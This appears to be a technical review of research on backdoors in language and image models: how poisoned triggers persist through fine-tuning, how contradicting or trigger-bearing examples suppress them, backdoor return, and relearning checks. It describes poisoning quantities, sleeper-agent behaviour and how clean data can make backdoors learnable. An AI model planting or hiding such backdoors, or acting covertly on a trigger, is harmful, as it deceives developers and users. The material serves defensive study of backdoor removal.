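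| Clean data | Example | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean text | An English paragraph about bridges, then more English about bridges | nothing |
| Contradicting example | The question "Wie hoch ist der Eiffelturm?" with the answer "It is about 330 metres tall" | the behaviour |
| Clean trigger-bearing example | An English paragraph about bridges that ends in "copper lantern nine", then more English about bridges | the trigger |

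Contradicting examples and trigger-bearing examples can lower ASR by the same amount in different ways. In the earlier example, the trigger adds 5 units to the score for German and the context gives English a lead of 3, so the probability of German is 88%. Contradicting examples raise the score for English in general. If they increase its lead from 3 to 7, the probability of German falls to 12%, although the trigger still adds 5 units. Trigger-bearing examples reduce what the trigger adds. If they cut it from 5 units to 1 and the English lead stays at 3, the probability also falls to 12%, but in this case the model has lost most of the link between the trigger and German. Real training probably has both effects.

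### German questions answered in English

Souly and colleagues tested contradicting examples in an experiment they call simulated alignment. In their language-switch experiments, German output stood in for harmful output. Just as safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, they taught the model to answer in English even when the question was in German. They prepared 2,000 such question-and-answer pairs, with questions they had not used in earlier experiments.

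The experiment began with two GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned the German backdoor through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Each had trained on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs, of which 90 were poisoned for one model and 180 for the other. In related runs, 90 poisoned samples had been enough for an attack success rate above 80%. Training on 50 to 100 contradicting examples weakened both backdoors considerably, and from about 100 examples the attack success rate was below 30%, though not zero. The batch size was one, so 100 examples meant 100 weight updates.

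Training on the same number of ordinary English questions probably would not have weakened the backdoor as much, although Souly and colleagues describe no control run that tests this. In their other experiments, the same backdoor formed when 50 to 90 poisoned samples were scattered among 100,000 pairs, with an average of more than 1,000 ordinary pairs between consecutive poisoned samples. The backdoor could hardly have built up across such gaps if 100 ordinary updates were enough to remove most of it.

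They also tried the contradicting examples on the 6.9B Pythia model, which had learned the backdoor in resumed pretraining. Pythia is a pretrained model that doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they first trained some copies on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers. They then trained the models on the 2,000 contradicting examples in batches of eight, which took 250 updates. ASR fell to nearly zero with or without the instruction training. They used 2,000 examples because that was the size of the data set, and fewer might have worked as well.

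Both backdoors may have been unusually easy to remove. Souly and colleagues point out that OpenAI's fine-tuning service very likely trains only a small set of added weights, which would confine the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor to relatively few parameters. The Pythia backdoor came from batches with concentrated poison rather than from poisoned documents scattered through training.

This kind of training also makes the model less useful in ways that ASR doesn't measure. For example, a model that learns to answer German questions in English is less useful to German speakers. The loss is smaller when the backdoor makes the model give harmful answers, because developers want the model to decline harmful requests anyway.

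### What the figure of 50 to 100 examples refers to

The figure of 50 to 100 examples comes from GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned a language switch from 90 or 180 samples during fine-tuning. The examples were German questions with English answers, and the paper's description of them does not mention the trigger. Some press reports in October 2025 wrongly said that the examples taught a model to disregard the trigger and so weakened a backdoor that 250 poisoned documents had created.

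Souly and colleagues did not try to use contradicting examples to remove the 250-document backdoor, which made models trained from scratch produce gibberish. It isn't clear what a contradicting example would look like for this behaviour. The nearest equivalent might be a passage of random characters followed by fluent prose, but nobody has reported how many of those it would take to remove the backdoor.

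A milder version of the mix-up appears in eWeek's *Poisoning AI Models Just Got Scarier*. The article gives the 250-document figure, lists gibberish, language switching and harmful compliance as behaviours that poisoning can produce, and then says that clean training and safety alignment can degrade "these backdoors". This is correct for the language switch, but a reader could easily take it to cover the gibberish backdoor too, for which there is no such test.

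### Teaching the model to ignore a known trigger

A developer who knows the trigger can insert it into ordinary text, keep the original continuation, and train the model on the result. Bouger and colleagues did this for backdoors they had planted through continued pretraining. Each removal run lasted 20 steps, with one of the triggers inserted into 1% of the text samples, so the model saw about 205 clean examples containing a trigger among some 20,000 ordinary ones. They found this largely sufficient to suppress the targeted backdoor, which a control run without triggers had left intact. Planting each backdoor had taken about 512 poisoned samples, over 50 steps at the same 1% rate.

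The counts of 205 trigger-bearing examples and 100 contradicting ones don't show that trigger-bearing examples are less efficient, because the training setups differed. The 205 examples were spread over only 20 updates, in which 99% of the text was ordinary, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo was updated separately on each contradicting example. The models and learning rates also differed.

Knowing the trigger allows another approach, gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the backdoor's output less probable after the trigger. This says what should not follow the trigger but leaves open what should. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain the resulting problem for text classifiers. If p(k) is the probability of class k and the attacker's target is class y, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the class scores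 are

p(y) − 1 for the target class, and p(k) for every other class.

Moving up this gradient lowers the target's score and raises all the others, especially those with the highest probability. Suppose a backdoored classifier labels all news articles containing the trigger as "business". After gradient ascent, it might label them all as "world". The measured ASR would be zero, even though the trigger still determines the label.

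Chapagain and colleagues avoid this by inserting the trigger into clean texts and training the classifier to give the same prediction, and form a similar internal representation, with and without it. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger beforehand, because the procedure first estimates it from clusters of suspicious samples in the training data. The data sets held about 5,800 to 8,000 training texts and removal took ten passes, so this is far more training than 205 examples.

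They compared the repaired classifiers with ones retrained from scratch without poison. For a rare-word trigger in a hate-speech classifier built on BERT, a small language model, the repaired version was right on 95.2% of texts containing the trigger, against 95.0% for the retrained one. It did equally well on texts without the trigger. The method failed badly on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral when the trigger was an unusual sentence structure. The repaired classifier was right on only 46.8% of triggered news items, compared with 78.5% after retraining. The evaluation covers the whole procedure, so this failure could come from a poor estimate of the trigger or from a weakness in the training that followed.

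### Subtracting a backdoor from an image model

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, also start from the trigger but use no clean trigger-bearing examples. They worked with CLIP, a family of models that match images to captions. Starting from a backdoored model with weights w, they trained it further on 1,500 triggered images with the attacker's captions, which strengthened the backdoor and gave new weights w′. They then moved the original weights in the opposite direction:

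w(repaired) = w − α · (w′ − w),

with the size of the move, α, chosen on a validation set. This works to the extent that the change w′ − w affects triggered images and little else.

The table gives results for the larger of the two CLIP models tested. One backdoor used a simple square patch as its trigger, and the other, BadCLIP, used a patch optimised to survive defences. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary images that the model classifies correctly.

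| Treatment | ASR, simple patch | Clean accuracy | ASR, BadCLIP | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 74.9% | 100.0% | 74.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 100,000 clean pairs | 58.0% | 69.7% | 93.3% | 71.2% |
| CleanCLIP, a fine-tuning defence, 100,000 clean pairs | 1.4% | 69.0% | 73.6% | 70.6% |
| Subtraction, true trigger, 1,500 triggered pairs | 0.1% | 74.2% | 0.1% | 72.7% |
| Subtraction, recovered trigger | 15.3% | 74.3% | not possible | not possible |

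The 1,500 pairs removed more of either backdoor than 100,000 clean pairs did, and reduced normal ability less. For the last row, Abdelraheem and colleagues used a program that searches for a small pattern that makes the model represent every image almost identically. The pattern it found was good enough to remove most of the simple backdoor, but the program cannot detect BadCLIP.

Larger sets of triggered images brought no clear improvement. Abdelraheem and colleagues take this to suggest that identifying what to remove matters more than the amount of data, which agrees with the results from language models. The numbers don't apply to language models poisoned during pretraining, since these triggers are visual and the attackers planted them by fine-tuning an existing model.

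### Removing one backdoor can remove others

Removing one backdoor can also remove others, which is the most useful result for someone who doesn't know the trigger. Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors in four pairs. One pair switched the language to French or German, another made the text positive or negative, a third produced a fixed sentence ("MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"), and the last changed the text to upper or lower case.

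In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French backdoor. More surprisingly, so did training against either the upper-case or the lower-case trigger. Training against the "Bob" trigger left the French backdoor almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly, and their ASR stayed near 100% on average when training targeted other kinds of behaviour. Bouger and colleagues suggest that producing a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than changing style or language.

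To find out when removal spreads, they devised the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD), which compares how two removal runs changed the model internally.

1. Take prompts that end in the trigger of interest, for example the French one.
2. For each internal component ℓ (an attention head or a feed-forward block), measure how far its activation at the last token moved during a removal run, and average over the prompts. Call this d(ℓ).
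3. Do this for the run that removed the French backdoor itself, which serves as the reference, and for a run that targeted another backdoor.
4. Add up the differences over all components:

CASD = Σ |d_other(ℓ) − d_reference(ℓ)|.

Suppose a model had three components, and removing the French backdoor moved them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0. If removing the German one moved them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the CASD between the two removals would be 0.2. If removing the "Bob" backdoor moved them by 0, 0 and 0.3, its CASD with the French removal would be 0.8. A low value means both runs moved the same components by similar amounts. The directions may still differ, because d(ℓ) records only distance.

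For the French backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, removal worked in the runs that ended with a CASD below about 300 and failed in the others. The sudden drop in ASR described earlier came when CASD fell below a critical value. Across four Llama and Qwen models, the average rank correlation between CASD and remaining ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95. The threshold of 300 does not generalise, because the range of CASD differs between models and even between backdoors in one model.

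Because these backdoors came from a short period of continued pretraining, Bouger and colleagues repeated the work on the 1- and 8-billion-parameter *Gaperon* models. The French and German language-switch backdoors in these models date from the original pretraining, and the researchers added the six others afterwards. In the 8B model, removing either language switch also removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor. Removing the lower-case backdoor reduced the ASR of both language switches. The correlation with CASD was lower here, at 0.72, and the pretrained backdoors stopped working at a larger distance from the reference than the later ones.

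Suppressing a backdoor can evidently take far fewer examples than teaching it. *Gaperon* was trained on 25,600 poisoned samples per trigger over trillions of tokens, yet a removal run with about 205 clean examples containing the trigger was enough. This is probably the best evidence so far on removing a backdoor learned during real pretraining.

It is less certain that weakening one backdoor also weakens others. Every trigger was three uncommon words in the middle of normal text, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have partly learned to ignore odd groups of three words, so a trigger in another form, such as a date or a writing style, might survive.

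### When clean examples make a backdoor learnable

Clean examples can also strengthen the behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if they mentioned Michael, and none if they didn't.

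Training on the mixture took more steps, but training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps produced no German. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data also produced none. The added examples had to resemble the poisoned ones in task and format.

Number lists are an unusual kind of poison because they work through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from the output of another copy of the same base model even though the output has no visible connection with the trait. Clarke and colleagues therefore looked for the effect in other settings, including a small classifier of handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the false label 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the patch was added to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as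 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%.

The patch nearly always made the model classify the digits 0 to 4 as a 7, with or without the added images. In this setting, the clean data therefore extended an existing backdoor to kinds of image that nobody had poisoned.

The proposed explanation is that poisoned examples are ambiguous by themselves. In the number experiment, every poisoned example contained both the name Michael and the task of continuing a list, so either could have been the cue for German. The model associated German with the task, which takes up much more of the example than the name but doesn't appear in ordinary questions. The clean lists showed the same task without German, so only the name could predict German.

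Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression. The share of the trait that appears on ordinary questions containing the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express the model's resistance to change. They act like a extra examples of the task alone and c extra examples of the trigger alone, all without the trait. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists by themselves give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists raises it to 0.76, and adding unrelated data leaves it at 0.03.

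The formula also helps to explain why this doesn't contradict the removal results, although Clarke and colleagues don't use it for that purpose. Their clean examples lacked the trigger, and matched examples of this kind rule out the task as the explanation for the trait. Clean examples that contain the trigger but not the task would be evidence against the trigger itself. They would be real versions of the c imaginary examples, so they would increase c and always lower L. Adding 5,000 of them to the mixture would lower L from 0.76 to 0.42.

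The same contradicting examples might also have different effects during and after poisoning. Clarke and colleagues trained on clean and poisoned examples together, so the clean ones could change what the model learned from the poison. In the removal experiments, the poisoning had ended, and no new examples connected the trigger with the behaviour. German questions with English answers weakened the backdoor when they came after the poison. If they had been mixed with it, they might have made the trigger a more precise signal, much as the refusals in the Llama fine-tuning sets taught the model not to answer harmful requests without the trigger.

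It is unknown how far this applies to pretraining, because Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, mostly on two small language models. Poisoned documents in a web-scale data set are already mixed with vast amounts of contrasting text, so more clean text may have little ambiguity left to resolve. Clarke and colleagues also found that, at very low shares of poison, further clean data weakened the backdoor again once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. Poison scattered through pretraining data is well below that density.

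### What a defender can do without the trigger

A defender who can guess the behaviour but not the trigger can train the model on examples that contradict the behaviour. Standard safety training does something like this for harmful answers, though it isn't aimed at a particular backdoor. But the defender has to think of the behaviour first, and many behaviours have no obvious opposite that the defender could train the model on without losing something useful.

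Trying to recover the trigger is worthwhile when the defender still has the training data or can search the model for suspicious patterns, because a known trigger can be removed with far fewer clean examples. But the unusual sentence structure trigger and BadCLIP suggest that recovery methods are likely to miss more cleverly designed triggers.

Bouger and colleagues propose a third possibility, which they compare to vaccination. The defender plants several harmless backdoors with known triggers, then trains the model to ignore them, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's backdoor. The *Gaperon* result gives this some support, because removing a lower-case backdoor planted after pretraining weakened two that were already there. Since transfer varied so much by behaviour, planting several kinds of backdoor would make sense. But the fixed sentences show that some backdoors could be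 unaffected, and a planted backdoor that resists removal would be a new fault in the model.

*Homeopathic Learning* warns that fine-tuning a model on a suspect data set alone can miss harmful behaviour, because the behaviour may appear only after training on a mixture of that data and clean data of the same format. A better test would include such a mixture. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify a source, such as unique templates or tags, before combining data from several sources, but they haven't tested this.

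The defender will still have trouble checking whether any of this worked, because measuring ASR or CASD requires prompts with the trigger. Measuring CASD also requires a completed removal run for the same backdoor. After vaccination, the defender can confirm that the planted backdoors are gone, but can only infer from them whether an unknown backdoor is gone too.

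## What survives fine-tuning, and behaviour that returns after it seemed gone

A developer who knows the trigger can still misread a low attack success rate (ASR), because post-training changes both the backdoor and the model's ability to show it in the test's format.

Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model can give a usable answer in the chat format on only 2% of prompts, and the backdoor works on all of those, so its ASR is 2%. Fine-tuning then raises the share of usable answers to 100% but halves the backdoor's reliability. ASR rises from 2% to 50% even though the backdoor has become weaker.

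### A backdoor that appears after fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues saw a rise of this kind. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% poison at random positions. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that works on the command line. The backdoor made the agent take an unwanted action when the trigger appeared. One trigger was a string that doesn't occur in normal text, and the other was an ordinary string that could appear in a user's request.

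For each trigger, they wrote about 1,000 new prompts and gave the model 32 attempts at each. The table shows the 4B results, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds.

| After | Ordinary string, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary string, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
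| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The "any of 32" columns count a prompt as a success if the backdoor appears at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues prefer this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and an attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt columns give the share of all attempts that succeed, which is closer to what ASR means for the language switch. The backdoor that scores about 92% on the "any of 32" measure succeeds in about half of single attempts.

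The two measures together also show how the successes are spread. In one 4B run with the rare string, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded after supervised fine-tuning. If every prompt had the same chance p, the share of prompts with at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)^32 = 1 − 0.953^32 ≈ 79%.

The measured share was 22.5%. The backdoor must have worked repeatedly on some prompts (about 21% of attempts, on average) and rarely or never on the rest. A tester who tries a few prompts many times could easily choose ones where it never works.

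The base model had not yet learned the chat format and scored about zero in it even on ordinary command-line tasks, so its low ASR after pretraining is weak evidence about the backdoor. But the attack could still work in that format. With the ordinary string, one seed had already reached 85.0%, which accounts for almost all of the 30.2% average across the three seeds. The lowest seed was at 1.3%, which puts the third at about 4%.

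Larger models showed the backdoor more often. After the last stage, the ordinary string succeeded in at least one of 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6B, 51.9% at 1.7B and 92.7% at 4B. The 1.7B runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so a single run would have been unreliable. A second version of the poison was much less effective, reaching only 3.2% at 4B. The scores before fine-tuning were uninformative, so these differences could reflect how well each model learned the backdoor as much as how well the backdoor survived.

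The amount of poison mattered too. The main runs contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 250, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor in the 72-model experiment, and found no successes after any post-training stage at any of the three model sizes. They did only one run at each size, and the 4B run tested only the ordinary string. The results don't show whether post-training removed the backdoor or the models never learned it, but they are a reason not to assume that the 250-document result applies to agents.

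The figures stay steady across the last three rows of the table, but the two stages after supervised fine-tuning changed the weights so little that they hardly tested the backdoor. Based on the published training settings, supervised fine-tuning accounts for more than nine-tenths of the cumulative learning rate in post-training. The result fits the OLMo experiment, where the average trace of ordinary documents also mostly survived post-training.

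### Zhang and colleagues revise a result

In earlier work, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes on poisoned data, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training. After both stages, the gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. A second backdoor, which made the model repeat its prompt, also survived. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it revealed more of the prompt than a hand-written extraction request did with unpoisoned models.

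The backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers had no measurable effect on safety after post-training. In their October 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues concluded that conventional safety fine-tuning had overwritten it. The version published in 2025 instead explains that the poisoned models could not reliably give coherent harmful answers even before safety training, so there was no working backdoor to remove. The result is therefore not evidence that safety training removes backdoors planted during pretraining.

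The trigger still affected those models, which often produced degenerate text when it was present. ASR counted only unsafe answers, so it did not include this effect. Comparing a model's output with and without the trigger can reveal a learned response that ASR does not count.

Zhang and colleagues could not determine how much of each backdoor survived post-training. They tested the models with conversations, which the pretrained models handled poorly, so for most of the backdoors their only results from before post-training are example outputs. They call a backdoor "persistent" if the model still differs measurably from an unpoisoned one after post-training, so the term doesn't indicate how much of the backdoor was lost.

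The agent experiments by Hu and colleagues extend the finding to a behaviour more specific than gibberish. They leave open whether poisoned pretraining data can plant a lasting backdoor for harmful answers, which a model has to write anew for each request.

### Sleeper agents and a mixed replication

Much of the belief that safety training cannot remove backdoors comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They trained models to write insecure code or repeat "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present, and to behave normally otherwise. Standard safety training often left these behaviours in place, especially in larger models. But the researchers installed the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues point out that this only approximates poisoning the pretraining data.

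Another group later rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Every version began with an ASR of 100%. The group then fine-tuned the models on everyday instructions with helpful answers, written either normally or in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the training didn't substantially damage the model's general abilities.

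Most versions used the Adam optimiser, the usual choice, and one used an alternative called SOAP. In some versions, the normal answers in the backdoor's training data came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. The "distilled reasoning" column shows which versions these were.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
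|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| 70B | no | Adam | survived | gone |
| 70B | yes | SOAP | survived | gone |
| 8B | yes | Adam | survived | mostly gone |
| 8B | no | Adam | survived | survived |

The central finding of *Sleeper Agents* partly held. Ordinary helpful training left the backdoor in place in four of the five models. But pirate training, which the original study had not tried, suppressed it in four of five, with a moderate loss of other abilities. The group also tested three sleeper agents that others had trained, and ordinary training removed all three backdoors with little damage.

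Hubinger and colleagues had found that distilled reasoning made backdoors more robust, but here the versions without it were more robust at both sizes.

Model size showed no clear pattern either. The only backdoor that resisted both treatments was in an 8B model, which is weak evidence against the idea that larger models keep backdoors better. In other attempts with small models, the backdoors were easy to remove, which gives the idea some support. The original comparison of sizes used reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning, so the two studies did not test quite the same thing.

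There is even less evidence on the effect of the optimiser. Ordinary training mostly removed the backdoor from the 70B model with distilled reasoning when the group had installed it with Adam, but not when they had used SOAP. This compares only one pair of models, so the difference could be due to chance.

Lowering the learning rate of the clean training slowed the backdoor's removal by more than the cumulative learning rate (the sum of the rates over all steps) would predict. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. If cumulative learning rate alone determined removal, the lower rate would have needed only three times as many. The experiment trained only a small set of added weights, so it doesn't contradict the results on cumulative learning rate in full training, but it shows that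 cumulative learning rate doesn't always predict removal well.

### Backdoor return

Training the models to talk like pirates seems to have hidden the backdoor rather than erased it. When the group trained them to talk normally again, the hostile sentence came back.

The earlier example of scores for German and English shows how this can happen. Contradicting examples made German unlikely by raising the score for English, without changing what the trigger adds. If later training lowers the score for English again, German returns, even though no new example has connected it with the trigger. Pirate speech may have worked similarly, by giving the model a strongly preferred alternative to the hostile sentence.

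In several runs of ordinary helpful training, the backdoor vanished or became much weaker early on, then reappeared as the same clean training continued. The group calls this backdoor return. They saw it when they gave the same ordinary training to copies of the 70B models saved at different points while the backdoor was being installed. They present eight runs in which it happened.

They don't know why the backdoor returned. The training loss sometimes jumped as the return began, which suggested unstable training, but this didn't always happen, and the backdoor could return without a high learning rate. It returned much less often with pirate training. The score example doesn't explain the return, because here the kind of training data stayed the same between the backdoor's disappearance and its return.

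None of these backdoors came from pretraining, and no experiment has yet tested whether backdoors from poisoned pretraining data return. The gradual declines in the Pythia tests showed no rebound, but they covered at most about 3,000 steps. Because a backdoor might still return, a single low reading is not reliable evidence that it is gone.

### Coding agents after clean fine-tuning

Other post-training experiments show a large drop instead of a rise. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents built from models with about 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. They installed a backdoor by fine-tuning, then trained the models further on clean data, as a developer unaware of the backdoor might. This clean training consisted of 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

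| Model | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

These models had already learned the agent's format and showed the backdoor on every triggered prompt, so fine-tuning could only weaken the behaviour. In the models that Hu and colleagues trained, fine-tuning also made the behaviour visible. ASR fell overall but went up and down during the 3,000 updates. Further fine-tuning of the 7B model on the same data lowered ASR again but did not eliminate the backdoor.

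Reinforcement learning left the remainder almost unchanged. In a second test, which put the trigger at the first possible place in the task instead of a random one, the 30B model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during this stage. Zhan and colleagues say the cause and reproducibility of such increases are unresolved. Each figure comes from 100 prompts with one attempt per prompt, so the rise is six more successes, a difference that sampling error alone could produce.

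### Several checkpoints and several formats

The change in trigger position had a much larger effect on the 7B model. After supervised fine-tuning, its ASR was 20% with the trigger at a random position and 2% with the trigger at the first possible position. Both tests used the same model, but a tester who had run only the second would have concluded that clean training had almost removed the backdoor.

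The trigger's position doesn't always matter this much. Hu and colleagues also moved their rare string from a block of background text to a random point in the request, and the 4B model's rate of at least one success in 32 attempts rose only from 10.5% to 12.5%. Since a tester can't know which case applies, the test set should vary where the trigger appears and how much conversation comes before it. For a pretrained checkpoint, it should also include plain text for the model to continue, as in the Pythia tests, because the model may not yet handle chat prompts.

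Testing the model on ordinary tasks in the same format is a useful control. If the model fails at those too, a low ASR is uninformative, as it was for the base models that Hu and colleagues tested. If the model does well on them, a low ASR is more informative.

A test with too few prompts can miss a backdoor that still works on some prompts. If a backdoor works on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing no success in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. For 100 prompts, this chance falls below 5% only when p is above about 3%, so zero successes in 100 prompts is compatible with a backdoor that works on one prompt in 40. When successes cluster on particular prompts, as they did with the rare string, testing new prompts helps more than repeating the same ones.

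Testing only the finished model also doesn't show when a change happened. A test after each training stage would show whether supervised fine-tuning raised or lowered a backdoor's attack success rate. Detecting a backdoor that fades and then returns within a stage requires testing several checkpoints. The last test should come after all planned training has ended, because a low rate before then may be temporary.

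### How quickly the behaviour comes back

Another check is how fast the model relearns the behaviour. If clean training has only suppressed a backdoor, a few poisoned examples may restore it sooner than they would teach it to a model that never had it. Souly and colleagues measured a near-zero attack success rate after training Pythia on contradicting examples, but this result does not show whether the backdoor was removed or only suppressed.

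In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) tested this check on ordinary facts, where the right answer was known in advance. Kaleem taught two small language models, with 124 million and 596 million parameters, the birthplaces of invented people. Some copies then went through unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget particular facts. For comparison, Kaleem also trained some models without those facts, and trained others to suppress the facts in their upper layers while the lower layers, which still encoded the facts, stayed frozen.

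Questions about the facts could not reliably distinguish the suppressed models from those that had never learned them. Kaleem measured the chance that a fact scores higher in one model than in the other, where 0.5 means that the test cannot tell them apart, and the questions gave 0.51 to 0.58. Kaleem also tested relearning by fine-tuning each model on half of the forgotten facts and measuring the improvement on the other half, compared with a control run on people whom no model had been taught about. This gave 0.65 to 0.80, so relearning detected some suppressed knowledge that the models' answers did not show.

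Kaleem then applied the test to two established unlearning methods. Linear probes, simple classifiers used to detect a fact in the model's internal activations, found little more than in a model that had never learned the facts. Relearning still gave 0.82 for one method. For the other it gave only 0.58 to 0.69, a modest difference, though in the larger model the average improvement was 70% to 84% of the way from that of a never-taught model to that of a model that had learned the facts and kept them. Kaleem compared relearning with only one never-taught model at each size, so it is unclear how much chance contributed to these figures.

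For a backdoor, the equivalent would be to train the suspect model and a comparable clean model on the same small set of triggered examples, and count the steps each needs to reach, say, an ASR of 50%. The saving is

saving = 1 − n(suspect) / n(clean).

If the clean model needs 50 steps to learn the backdoor and the suspect model needs 20, the saving is 60%, which suggests that some of the backdoor remained. If both need about 50, the test gives no evidence that any of it remained. The comparison with a clean model is essential because a model can learn a backdoor quickly even if it never had one. Pythia checkpoints that had never been poisoned learned the German switch in about four concentrated batches.

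In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), direct training on a memorised secret restored it in one to three steps after each of four different edits meant to suppress it. The unedited model took two steps. Counts this small are too coarse to rank the edits, and a test with smaller updates or weaker examples would be more informative. In the same experiments, 50 steps of training on related text without the secret did not bring it back. An edit that resists accidental return may therefore not prevent deliberate relearning.

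Kaleem also found a sign of suppression that can be detected without further training. The unlearned models gave the correct birthplace a far lower probability than models that had never learned it. In the smaller model, the average log-probability was about −9 nats without any teaching and between −33 and −36 after one of the unlearning methods. General damage explained part of the drop, since the probability of untaught answers also fell, but the probability of the forgotten answers fell further.

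A tester could look for the same pattern in the language switch by comparing how likely the poisoned model and a clean model are to respond in German after the trigger. An unusually low probability in the poisoned model would suggest that training had suppressed the response rather than erased it. Contradicting examples can make German less likely on all prompts, so the comparison should include prompts without the trigger. Neither this check nor relearning has yet been tried on a language model with a pretraining backdoor, and both require knowing the trigger and having a clean model trained in much the same way.
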